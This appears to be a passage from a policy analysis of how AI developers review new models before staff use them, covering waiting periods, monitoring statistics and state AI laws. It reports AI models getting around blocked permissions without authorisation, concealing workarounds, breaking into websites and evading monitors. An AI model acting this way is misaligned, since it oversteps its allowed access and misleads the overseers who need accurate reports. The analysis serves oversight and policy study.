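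The biggest change since February is what ends the restriction. The first review had a fixed length, and the team had to fit its tests into it. The later delay continued while the company did more testing and strengthened the safeguards the model would work under, which should reduce the temptation to look only for blatant failures. But the company published neither the delay's length nor a condition for ending it, so outsiders can't tell whether it waited until the work was finished or until it needed the model.

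The scope is less clear than that of the February review. "Full internal deployment" implies that some staff could already use the model, but not which staff, or whether they had agentic tools. Under the February restriction, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools and gave access only to a small testing group, according to its April system card.

Amodei also didn't say who had the authority to impose or lift the delay, whereas the system card named research leadership. Amodei presented several of the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Under one of them, according to Johnson, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They could check whether future pre-use reviews took place and how thorough they were, although access alone doesn't give them the power to block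 a deployment.

### Comparable practices at other developers

Among the other developers, OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic's practice. According to its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, and during internal deployment it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. Anthropic's review, by contrast, had to end before wide internal use could start.

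OpenAI and Anthropic use similar methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic's team used much the same kinds of evidence in February, when it combined an automated audit with a replay of real prompts and a review of behaviour in training. The main difference is whether a company uses the results to decide if staff can use a model, or to learn about a model they are already using.

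The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would also serve as a checkpoint, but an earlier one, before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. Such a checkpoint could catch a problem before staff used the model, and it would apply while models learn many of their agentic skills. Developers would still need a review before staff first use the model, because a model that is safe to train in a sealed environment may not be safe to connect to the company's codebase.

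OpenAI put many Astra workloads on hold in August after a provisional judgement about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's February review applied before the company had made any such judgement, which is the main advantage of reviewing a model before use while its capabilities are still being assessed.

The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not require a period of alignment testing before staff first use a model. The nearest equivalent is Google DeepMind's safety case requirement for large-scale internal use, which applies only to models that have reached one of the lab's research thresholds. Any of these companies may still run a review as internal practice, although xAI reported no formal requirement in 2025.

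## How long staff used new models before a determination, and what that use revealed

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after it passed the 24-hour review. The company published its conclusions about the model's capabilities 42 days later, on April 7. This is probably the best-documented pending period so far, because most developers never give the date staff first used a model.

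### The 42 days of Mythos Preview

The 42 days run to publication, and Anthropic may have made its decision days or weeks earlier, since the system card is about 245 pages long and someone had to write and approve it. For ordinary staff, the pending period was therefore at most 42 days. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives a consistent figure, reporting that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

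For part of those six weeks, staff also used versions of the model that came before the final snapshot, which produced most of the results in the card. They received what Anthropic calls the first early version on February 24, and the card describes these earlier versions only in places.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the card, the company had deployed the model across research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes with little human interaction. The model could not manage access controls, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, such as planting a backdoor in code or corrupting a later model's training data. The company could not rule out any of these actions based on the model's limited permissions alone.

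### Should the February Risk Report have covered it?

On February 24, Anthropic also published a Risk Report and version 3.0 of its policy. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6, so readers who later saw that date in the system card asked publicly why Mythos Preview was missing from the report.

Version 3.0 required a Risk Report to cover every public model, but an internal model only if Anthropic had determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The case for including Mythos Preview is that Anthropic was already worried enough to hold the 24-hour review. "Could pose" is a low standard, and a company probably wouldn't take that precaution with a model that didn't meet it.

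The opposing argument, which fits the rule's wording better, is that a worry does not count as a determination. By February 24 Anthropic had not published any conclusion about weapons or automated research, and may not have reached one. The review had also just found no coherent misaligned goals.

 

The omission looks worse given the purpose of the rule, because people read a Risk Report to learn about the risk from all of a company's models, and this report left out the most capable one.

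The dates are poor evidence that Anthropic timed staff access to keep the model out of the report, as some readers suspected. Waiting one more day would have clearly kept the model out, with almost no downside. Instead, staff access and the report fell on the same day, which left it unclear which came first. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the question publicly.

Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The system card came out on April 7. If the card was the required discussion and Anthropic met its deadline, it made the determination no earlier than March 8, 12 days after staff began using the model on February 24.

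The same dispute would be less likely today, because under the coverage date in version 3.4, a report published on February 24 could have described the situation as of January 25. By contrast, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. Under that standard, Anthropic would have needed a report on Mythos Preview by February 24, although it would have had little more than the results of the 24-hour review to put in it.

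### Unreleased models, and cases at other developers

Anthropic's August Risk Report covers two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and thezvi reports that Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Staff use Model 2 heavily. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay about the report, quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, though less capable in some areas.

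Anthropic has not said when its staff began using Model 2. The report describes the company's models as of July 15 and came out on August 14. If staff were already using Model 2 on July 15, they had used it for at least 30 days, and possibly much longer, before the public could read an assessment of it.

OpenAI's most definite dates are for Astra. The company made its firm finding about the model's hacking ability 25 days after its provisional judgement. The dates don't show how long staff had been using the model before anyone became suspicious.

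There is even less evidence about Google. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16, but it doesn't give the date when any of them first used a particular model.

| Model | Earlier date | Later date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24: staff begin to use it | April 7: Anthropic publishes its conclusions | 42 |
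| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 15: date the Risk Report describes | August 14: Anthropic publishes the report | 30, plus any earlier use |
| OpenAI's Astra | August 7: provisional judgement | September 1: firm finding | 25, plus any earlier use |

Three cases from two companies are too few to show how long staff typically use a new model before a determination. Companies are also more likely to publish dates for models that worried them, which take the longest to assess.

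### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the hardest to put a date on. The company declared on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, but it based this judgment on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, not on any model then in use.

Anthropic's denials grew less confident in the months before the declaration. In April the company found that the gains in Mythos Preview were above the previous trend but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. In August it reported a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two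 plausible. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low and said the model was well below its human researchers and engineers.

METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the company's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters formally because the threshold is exactly two, but little changes inside the company when the number moves from 1.97 to 2.03.

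Anthropic's declaration was not about one model, so no single period of staff use preceded it. But staff had worked with the models behind the speed-up for months. By November 10, 259 days had passed since they first received Mythos Preview, and 118 days since the July date that the August report describes. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, staff used them for nearly four months before Anthropic declared, on other grounds, that it had met the threshold.

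Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers move faster. The evaluators add that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold before the August report. thezvi found the new wording acceptable but harder to parse, and expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A company that can reword a threshold while still assessing its models against it has some control over when it makes its determination.

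### What staff use of Mythos Preview revealed

Anthropic summarises the most worrying behaviour it saw during staff use of Mythos Preview as "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". When an obstacle blocked a user's task, early versions of the model occasionally got around it in a way nobody had authorised. In a few cases the model hid what it had done. The card includes case studies of the model concealing a workaround for missing permissions and concealing its access to the correct answer to a problem.

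Anthropic says the model was trying too hard to finish difficult tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. The evidence favours this explanation, since the model's actions in the incidents Anthropic describes served the task it had been given. The explanation is only partly reassuring for a company that gives a model long tasks on its own systems, because an agent can do serious damage while trying to do what someone asked.

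Anthropic also writes that it found some of the problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally. The *Alignment Risk Update* refers to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at this model's level of capability, but judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

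Warnings also came from training. While monitoring it, Anthropic had seen the model gain more access within its computing environment after being blocked, which the company considered related to what it later saw in use. Anthropic had also screened the training tasks for ones that would reward cheating, but some got through. At least part of the pattern was therefore visible in training records, and a developer that knew what to look for might find a problem of this kind there before giving the model to staff, though it is easier to know what to look for after the problem has been found.

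### What a low rate can and cannot show

In early versions of Mythos Preview, the rate of clear cover-ups was below one in a million transcripts. If the monitor works reasonably well, a rate that low shows that the model does not habitually misbehave in the open. A company can also use such rates to compare two models, provided that the same monitor checks both and staff give them similar work.

The number of incidents at a given rate depends on how much the company uses the model. Suppose a monitor flags 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) for attempts to get around restrictions. If staff and their agents generate ten million completions, it flags 1,000.

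Some of those flags will be false alarms, and the monitor will miss some real attempts. The number of real attempts is

flags × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of real attempts that the monitor catches.

If a monitor raises 1,000 flags and 80% of them are correct, it has caught 800 attempts. The actual total is 1,600 if the monitor catches half of all attempts and 16,000 if it catches one in twenty, and the published rate is the same in both cases. A developer can estimate the share the monitor catches by planting known examples, but the attempts a capable model hides best may look nothing like those examples.

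The rate also depends on whether it is measured per completion, per task or per restriction. An agent might need 500 completions to finish one long task. If each completion has an independent 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get around a restriction, about 5% of such tasks will contain at least one attempt. Most completions also give the model no reason to break a rule. If the model meets a restriction in only one completion in a hundred, an overall rate of 0.01% means that it tries to get around 1% of the restrictions it meets.

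A rate also doesn't measure how bad the incidents were. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and broke into real websites in three of those cases. That is a rate of about 0.002%, well below the one in the example. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that an unreleased model carried out one of the three break-ins. Anthropic found the break-ins only in a large retrospective review begun after events at OpenAI, so for some time the rate calculated from its own monitoring would have been zero.

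### Why a determination depends partly on staff use

Developers want to know what a model can do before staff use it widely, but some of the evidence comes from staff using it.

The clearest example is the threshold for automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February Risk Report, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer settle whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

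Staff use also provides evidence about misalignment. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. For the first estimate, it drew on pilot internal use, alignment tests, training records and experience with earlier models. It gave experience with earlier models less weight than before because the jump from Opus 4.6 was so large, which made evidence from the new model itself more important.

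Outsiders can help assess released models. To assess Opus 4.6, METR drew on its own tests and on impressions from the model's public deployment. When the company doesn't plan to release a model, as with Model 2, staff are almost the only people who can report on its everyday use.

A complete ban on use until the determination would therefore remove evidence needed for the determination. But experts can test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking without giving it to the rest of the company. Some evidence about research ability also comes from set tasks. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, according to thezvi. That is higher than the score of the later Mythos 5, which is a reason to be careful with a single result. The need for evidence from use justifies some use by some staff, but it doesn't by itself justify opening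 a model to thousands of people.

### Whether a small group could supply the evidence

The developer could instead give the model to a small group with limited permissions and base its determination on what they find. This would work for the survey evidence, because Anthropic's survey had only 16 respondents.

A survey of 16 people provides limited evidence, regardless of who else has access to the model. If 16 researchers chosen at random all agreed that a model could not replace an entry-level colleague, up to 17% of all the company's researchers might still disagree (1 − 0.05^(1/16), at 95% confidence). With 50 respondents, the figure falls to about 6%. A group of 50 would therefore provide better evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4.6, and nearly all staff would still not have access. The company would need to choose people from different teams and give them time to learn what the model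 does well. If it chose only enthusiasts, or only people who urgently wanted a better model, that bias would matter more than the number of respondents.

The group could also run a controlled comparison, which is rare in ordinary use, by randomly assigning half of its tasks to the new model and half to the old one. The work would be done on a copy of the codebase cut off from the company's live systems. This would give a more reliable estimate of how much the model speeds up individual tasks than asking staff across the company for their impressions. It would not measure how much faster the company's research as a whole would go, because that also depends on computing power, how quickly people can review results, and how teams reorganise their work around the model.

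Rare behaviour is harder to detect. If 50 engineers and their agents produced 10,000 transcripts a day, they would need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts. More agents would produce transcripts faster, but 50 people would still think of a limited range of tasks. They would also know they were in a trial and might watch the model more closely than a busy colleague would three months later.

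A restricted group can therefore supply most of the evidence for a capability determination, but much less of the information a company needs about rare misbehaviour. To get that information, the company has to widen access at some point and rely on monitoring. thezvi, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, agrees that pilot internal use is valuable if the company monitors it properly.

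### METR's October review of the monitoring

On October 20, 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

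If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, a company can't rely on that reason during the pending period, when it doesn't yet know what the new model can do. It would have to rely more on monitoring, which the reviewers found weaker than it looked.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that the company was starting to give a METR team employee-like access, but Jurkovic and colleagues had begun under the older terms. METR had examined the monitors more directly earlier in the year. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test inside Anthropic in which a researcher, standing in for a misbehaving model, got past the monitors with modest effort. But METR expected evasion to be very hard for the models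 of the time, because monitors could also catch them planning it.

That reassurance holds only if the model plans in writing and a monitor reads what it writes. The August Risk Report gives reason to doubt both. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to quite a lot of grading pressure. The company also disclosed that, in one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring, so no rate of flagged behaviour would include what they did.

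## Waiting periods before a new model may help build its successors

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it in research that makes later models more capable. He wants to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Amodei treats it as a spectrum. At one end, companies already use models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its own successor, which would build the next, without any person intervening or understanding the work. He thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it.

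### What the 14-day wait covers

The wait covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", a phrase quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic has not explained whether this means its own frontier or the industry's, or how large an advance has to be. If any advance over the company's own models is enough, Model 2 would count, even though it is only slightly ahead of Mythos 5.

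The waiting period bars staff from using the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety and security teams can still use it, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The wording also lets staff chat with the model or have it write code for the company's products. The wait therefore does little to prevent insider misuse, or to stop an agent that, on its first day of use, works around a permission it lacks.

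The exception for safety work also means that a new model could still influence its successor during the 14 days. For example, safety researchers might have the new model write examples that teach the next one to refuse dangerous requests, and a misaligned model could corrupt those examples.

The word "aimed" makes the rule depend on purpose, which is hard to determine for work on shared infrastructure. If an engineer asked the model to repair the software that schedules computing jobs, the repair would help the safety team, the product team and the people training the next model. Anthropic would have to decide whether the rule covers the repair, and it has published no guidance on such cases.

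Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Its current framework predates the announcement, so the company could end the wait without amending the framework. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may also lengthen the wait.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic counts the 14 days from the end of training, but that date can be hard to determine. For example, the company kept adjusting Mythos Preview's training after staff had begun to use it.

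Imagine a model whose main training ends on day 0, followed by a new post-training snapshot every week until day 42. The date on which researchers may use it depends on how the company counts:

- With a single clock from day 0, every snapshot becomes available on day 14. A much stronger snapshot finished on day 42 could go into research the same day.
- With a separate clock for each snapshot, researchers get the day 0 version on day 14 and the day 7 version on day 21. They always work with a version that is two to three weeks old.
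- With a clock that starts when all training ends, the wait runs from day 42 to day 56. Read very literally, the commitment would let researchers use snapshots before day 42, stop for two weeks and then start again. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend that.

annawang, whose proposal would bar all internal use except safety testing, has a way to fix the starting date. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, and the clock for that snapshot would start when the auditor received it. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. The developer could go on training a snapshot during its wait, because a ban on that would encourage companies to take fewer snapshots for testing.

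Under the same proposal, the wait applies to a family of models once any snapshot is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named snapshot, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

### The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law

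Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". That sounds like a higher bar than advancing the frontier, so the law might cover fewer models than Anthropic's experiment does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone much further and suggested allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

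Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step". Häggström explains the gap by saying that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also points to investors, who want models released fast enough to keep up with rivals. Both explanations fit Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal requirement would bind those companies equally, but not developers in China.

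### A fixed wait or a wait for the determination

A wait of 14 or 60 days can end before the developer knows what the model can do. Staff first used Mythos Preview 42 days before Anthropic published its conclusions. If the waiting period had started with that first use, a 14-day wait would have allowed 28 days of research use before publication, and a 60-day wait would have allowed none.

The table compares these waits with a rule that bars research use until the determination is complete.

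| Time to determination | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Wait for the determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Research starts 4 days after the determination | Research starts 50 days after it | Research starts on day 10 |
| 42 days | 28 days of research use before it | Research starts 18 days after it | Research starts on day 42 |
| 100 days | 86 days of research use before it | 40 days of research use before it | Research starts on day 100 |

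The fixed waits work worst when a determination takes longest, which tends to happen with the models that are hardest to judge. They also end regardless of what the tests have found, and Anthropic's commitment doesn't require anyone to complete a test during the 14 days.

One important advantage of a fixed wait is that the developer can't shorten it by deciding faster. If the wait ended when the developer made its determination, every day of further testing would delay the company's own research, and the people who sign off would know it. The determination may also come late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on November 9 that Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration in research. Anthropic declared the next day that it had met the threshold.

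A strict rule would also need an exception for a small, controlled trial, because some evidence comes only from use. With that exception, a developer could combine the two approaches by holding a model back until day 60 or the determination, whichever is later. It would hold back a model assessed in 42 days until day 60, and one assessed in 100 days until day 100.

Amodei's legislative principles contain elements of both. Alongside the waiting period, companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards to limiting the computing power used for AI research, because blocking rewards companies for making their technology safer.

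The AI Futures Project disagrees with him about limits on computing power. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research to be about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would prefer both, because a cap would slow research immediately and a waiting period would bring longer-term benefits.

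In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton argues for a simpler rule, under which companies would do internal research only with models the public can also use. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. If 1.5 points is about a month of progress, as thezvi estimated, the lead was a little over three months. Brinton's rule would keep Model 2 out of research for as long as Anthropic declined to release it. It would also give the company a strong reason to release models before its safeguards against public misuse were ready.

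### How much a wait slows research

The effect of a waiting period depends first on how much AI already contributes to research. The best evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

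Both numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

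These figures give a rough upper limit on the progress lost during one 14-day wait at today's pace. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for 0.72 ÷ 1.9, or about 38%, of current progress. Researchers who used no AI models for 14 days would therefore lose about five days of progress. Anthropic's wait withholds only the newest model, so the loss should be smaller.

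The losses add up over several generations of models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
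|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for waits of 60 to 90 days also rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. The estimates for a 14-day wait assume that it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but an experimental policy might end sooner. A delay at one company also matters less to the world if a competitor reaches the same point first.

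The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already available, which, as Gould and Bostock note, is only slightly behind the new one. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and he hoped for an extra year or two. On these estimates, even the 60-day wait would provide about four months.

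Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model is a separate measure. Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Other research continues during those six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which may be true of its commercial cost.

### Objections and replies

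Häggström considers 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the company would gain 84 days (6 × 14). Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, for a somewhat different endpoint, is less than half of that because research continues during the waits in their model.

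Lifland is more favourable, calling the effect of a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique. A company that has never withheld a model from its researchers must work out who counts as a capabilities researcher and how to enforce the restriction. It is better to learn this over two weeks than under a 90-day legal requirement. Amodei adds that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

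A voluntary rule is also easy to drop. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this criticism of Amodei's September essay, which compared outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do. Karpf also remarks that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei's request for legislation partly answers Karpf, but until Congress acts, Anthropic faces no penalty for ending the wait early.

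Outsiders can't easily check compliance either, because they can't see when training ended or what researchers do with a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo Research is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument fits this case well. METR's November assessment already included a chart that placed internal snapshots by the date most Anthropic employees could use them. Evaluators inside the company could collect the dates that a fixed wait depends on, but it would be much harder for them to establish what each session was for.

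Anthropic's exception for safety and security work addresses the concern that a waiting period would slow the research needed to make models safe. But it also makes the waiting period harder to enforce, because some work, such as a better method for training a model to follow instructions, can improve both safety and usefulness. A broader exception would delay less safety research but let more capabilities research continue, labeled as safety work.

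The main argument against a longer unilateral wait is that the company would lose ground to competitors. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Someone who thinks the risk is manageable, or that a less careful company would take the lead, won't accept that. But the modelling makes it hard to argue that a 14-day wait is both a serious safeguard and a serious sacrifice, because if research continues almost as fast on the previous model, the wait gives the world little extra time and barely sets Anthropic back against its competitors.

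Rivals have so far shown more support for slowing down in general than for a waiting period. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours of his making it in September, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. None of the four companies appears to have adopted a waiting period in the days after Anthropic's announcement. Constantin reports that on November 29, the day before that announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

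Amodei expects good practices to spread because companies compete for staff and customers who care about them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic's position at the front also pushes its rivals to move faster. A rival that copied the 14-day wait could still start using each new model to help build its successor on day 15.

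## What the law requires before or during internal use

Three legal regimes deal with internal use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. None of them clearly requires a developer to finish a risk assessment before staff may use a new model, and none imposes a waiting period like the one Amodei wants Congress to enact. The EU code comes closest, because one of its sentences, read literally, forbids use until the developer has judged the risk acceptable.

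### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

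The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, two of which concern internal use. The company must describe its approach to reviewing its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

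Requiring a company to review its assessments is weaker than requiring it to finish them. The law doesn't specify which tests the company must have run by the time wide internal use begins, or what result would rule out internal use. A framework could have research leaders review early automated results before wide use and expert tests a month later, and still describe an approach, as the law requires.

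The law also doesn't define "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees, the amount of computing power, or how much the model does without supervision. The company can define the term in its framework or leave it vague. The item on managing risk from internal use doesn't include the word "extensively", so the framework should also cover a small pilot.

The law's main publication duty does not apply to staff use. A developer must publish a transparency report, with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party.

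The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes legally enforceable once the company puts it in the framework, which also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less. A company that promises no staff use before the determination risks a penalty that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

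A company can change its framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law as written seems to let it relax a rule on internal use, open a model to staff the same day and tell the public a month later. The company is still barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.

### What California learns, and when

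Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. The next summary isn't due any sooner when staff start using a new model. Developers only have to summarize assessments they have made, so a company that hasn't yet assessed its newest model may have nothing to send about it.

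Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August 2025 draft of the bill that included a provision on publishing internal use assessments. By September, lawmakers had replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The final law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of serious incidents, but does not require it to review the summaries.

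The incident rules are more useful while an assessment is pending, because they don't depend on a determination. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes hid what they had done, but Anthropic could argue that a model covering up a shortcut on a coding task doesn't show such an increase in risk.

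SB 53 also protects employees who warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the law. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who only uses the new model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposes no duties yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the law with California's.

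Much of the wording is the same, including "use it extensively internally", which New York also leaves undefined. But the amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter in several ways that matter for internal use:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where California asks only how it "approaches" them.
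- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- The office may pass those summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.
- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.
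- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could define "extensively" in those rules, and that definition might eventually matter more than any of the differences above. New York's amended act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower provisions.

New York sets one condition that a company must meet before its staff there can use a new model. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but includes nothing about what the model can do. The company normally renews it every two years and doesn't have to file a new one just because it has a new model.

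### The EU code of practice

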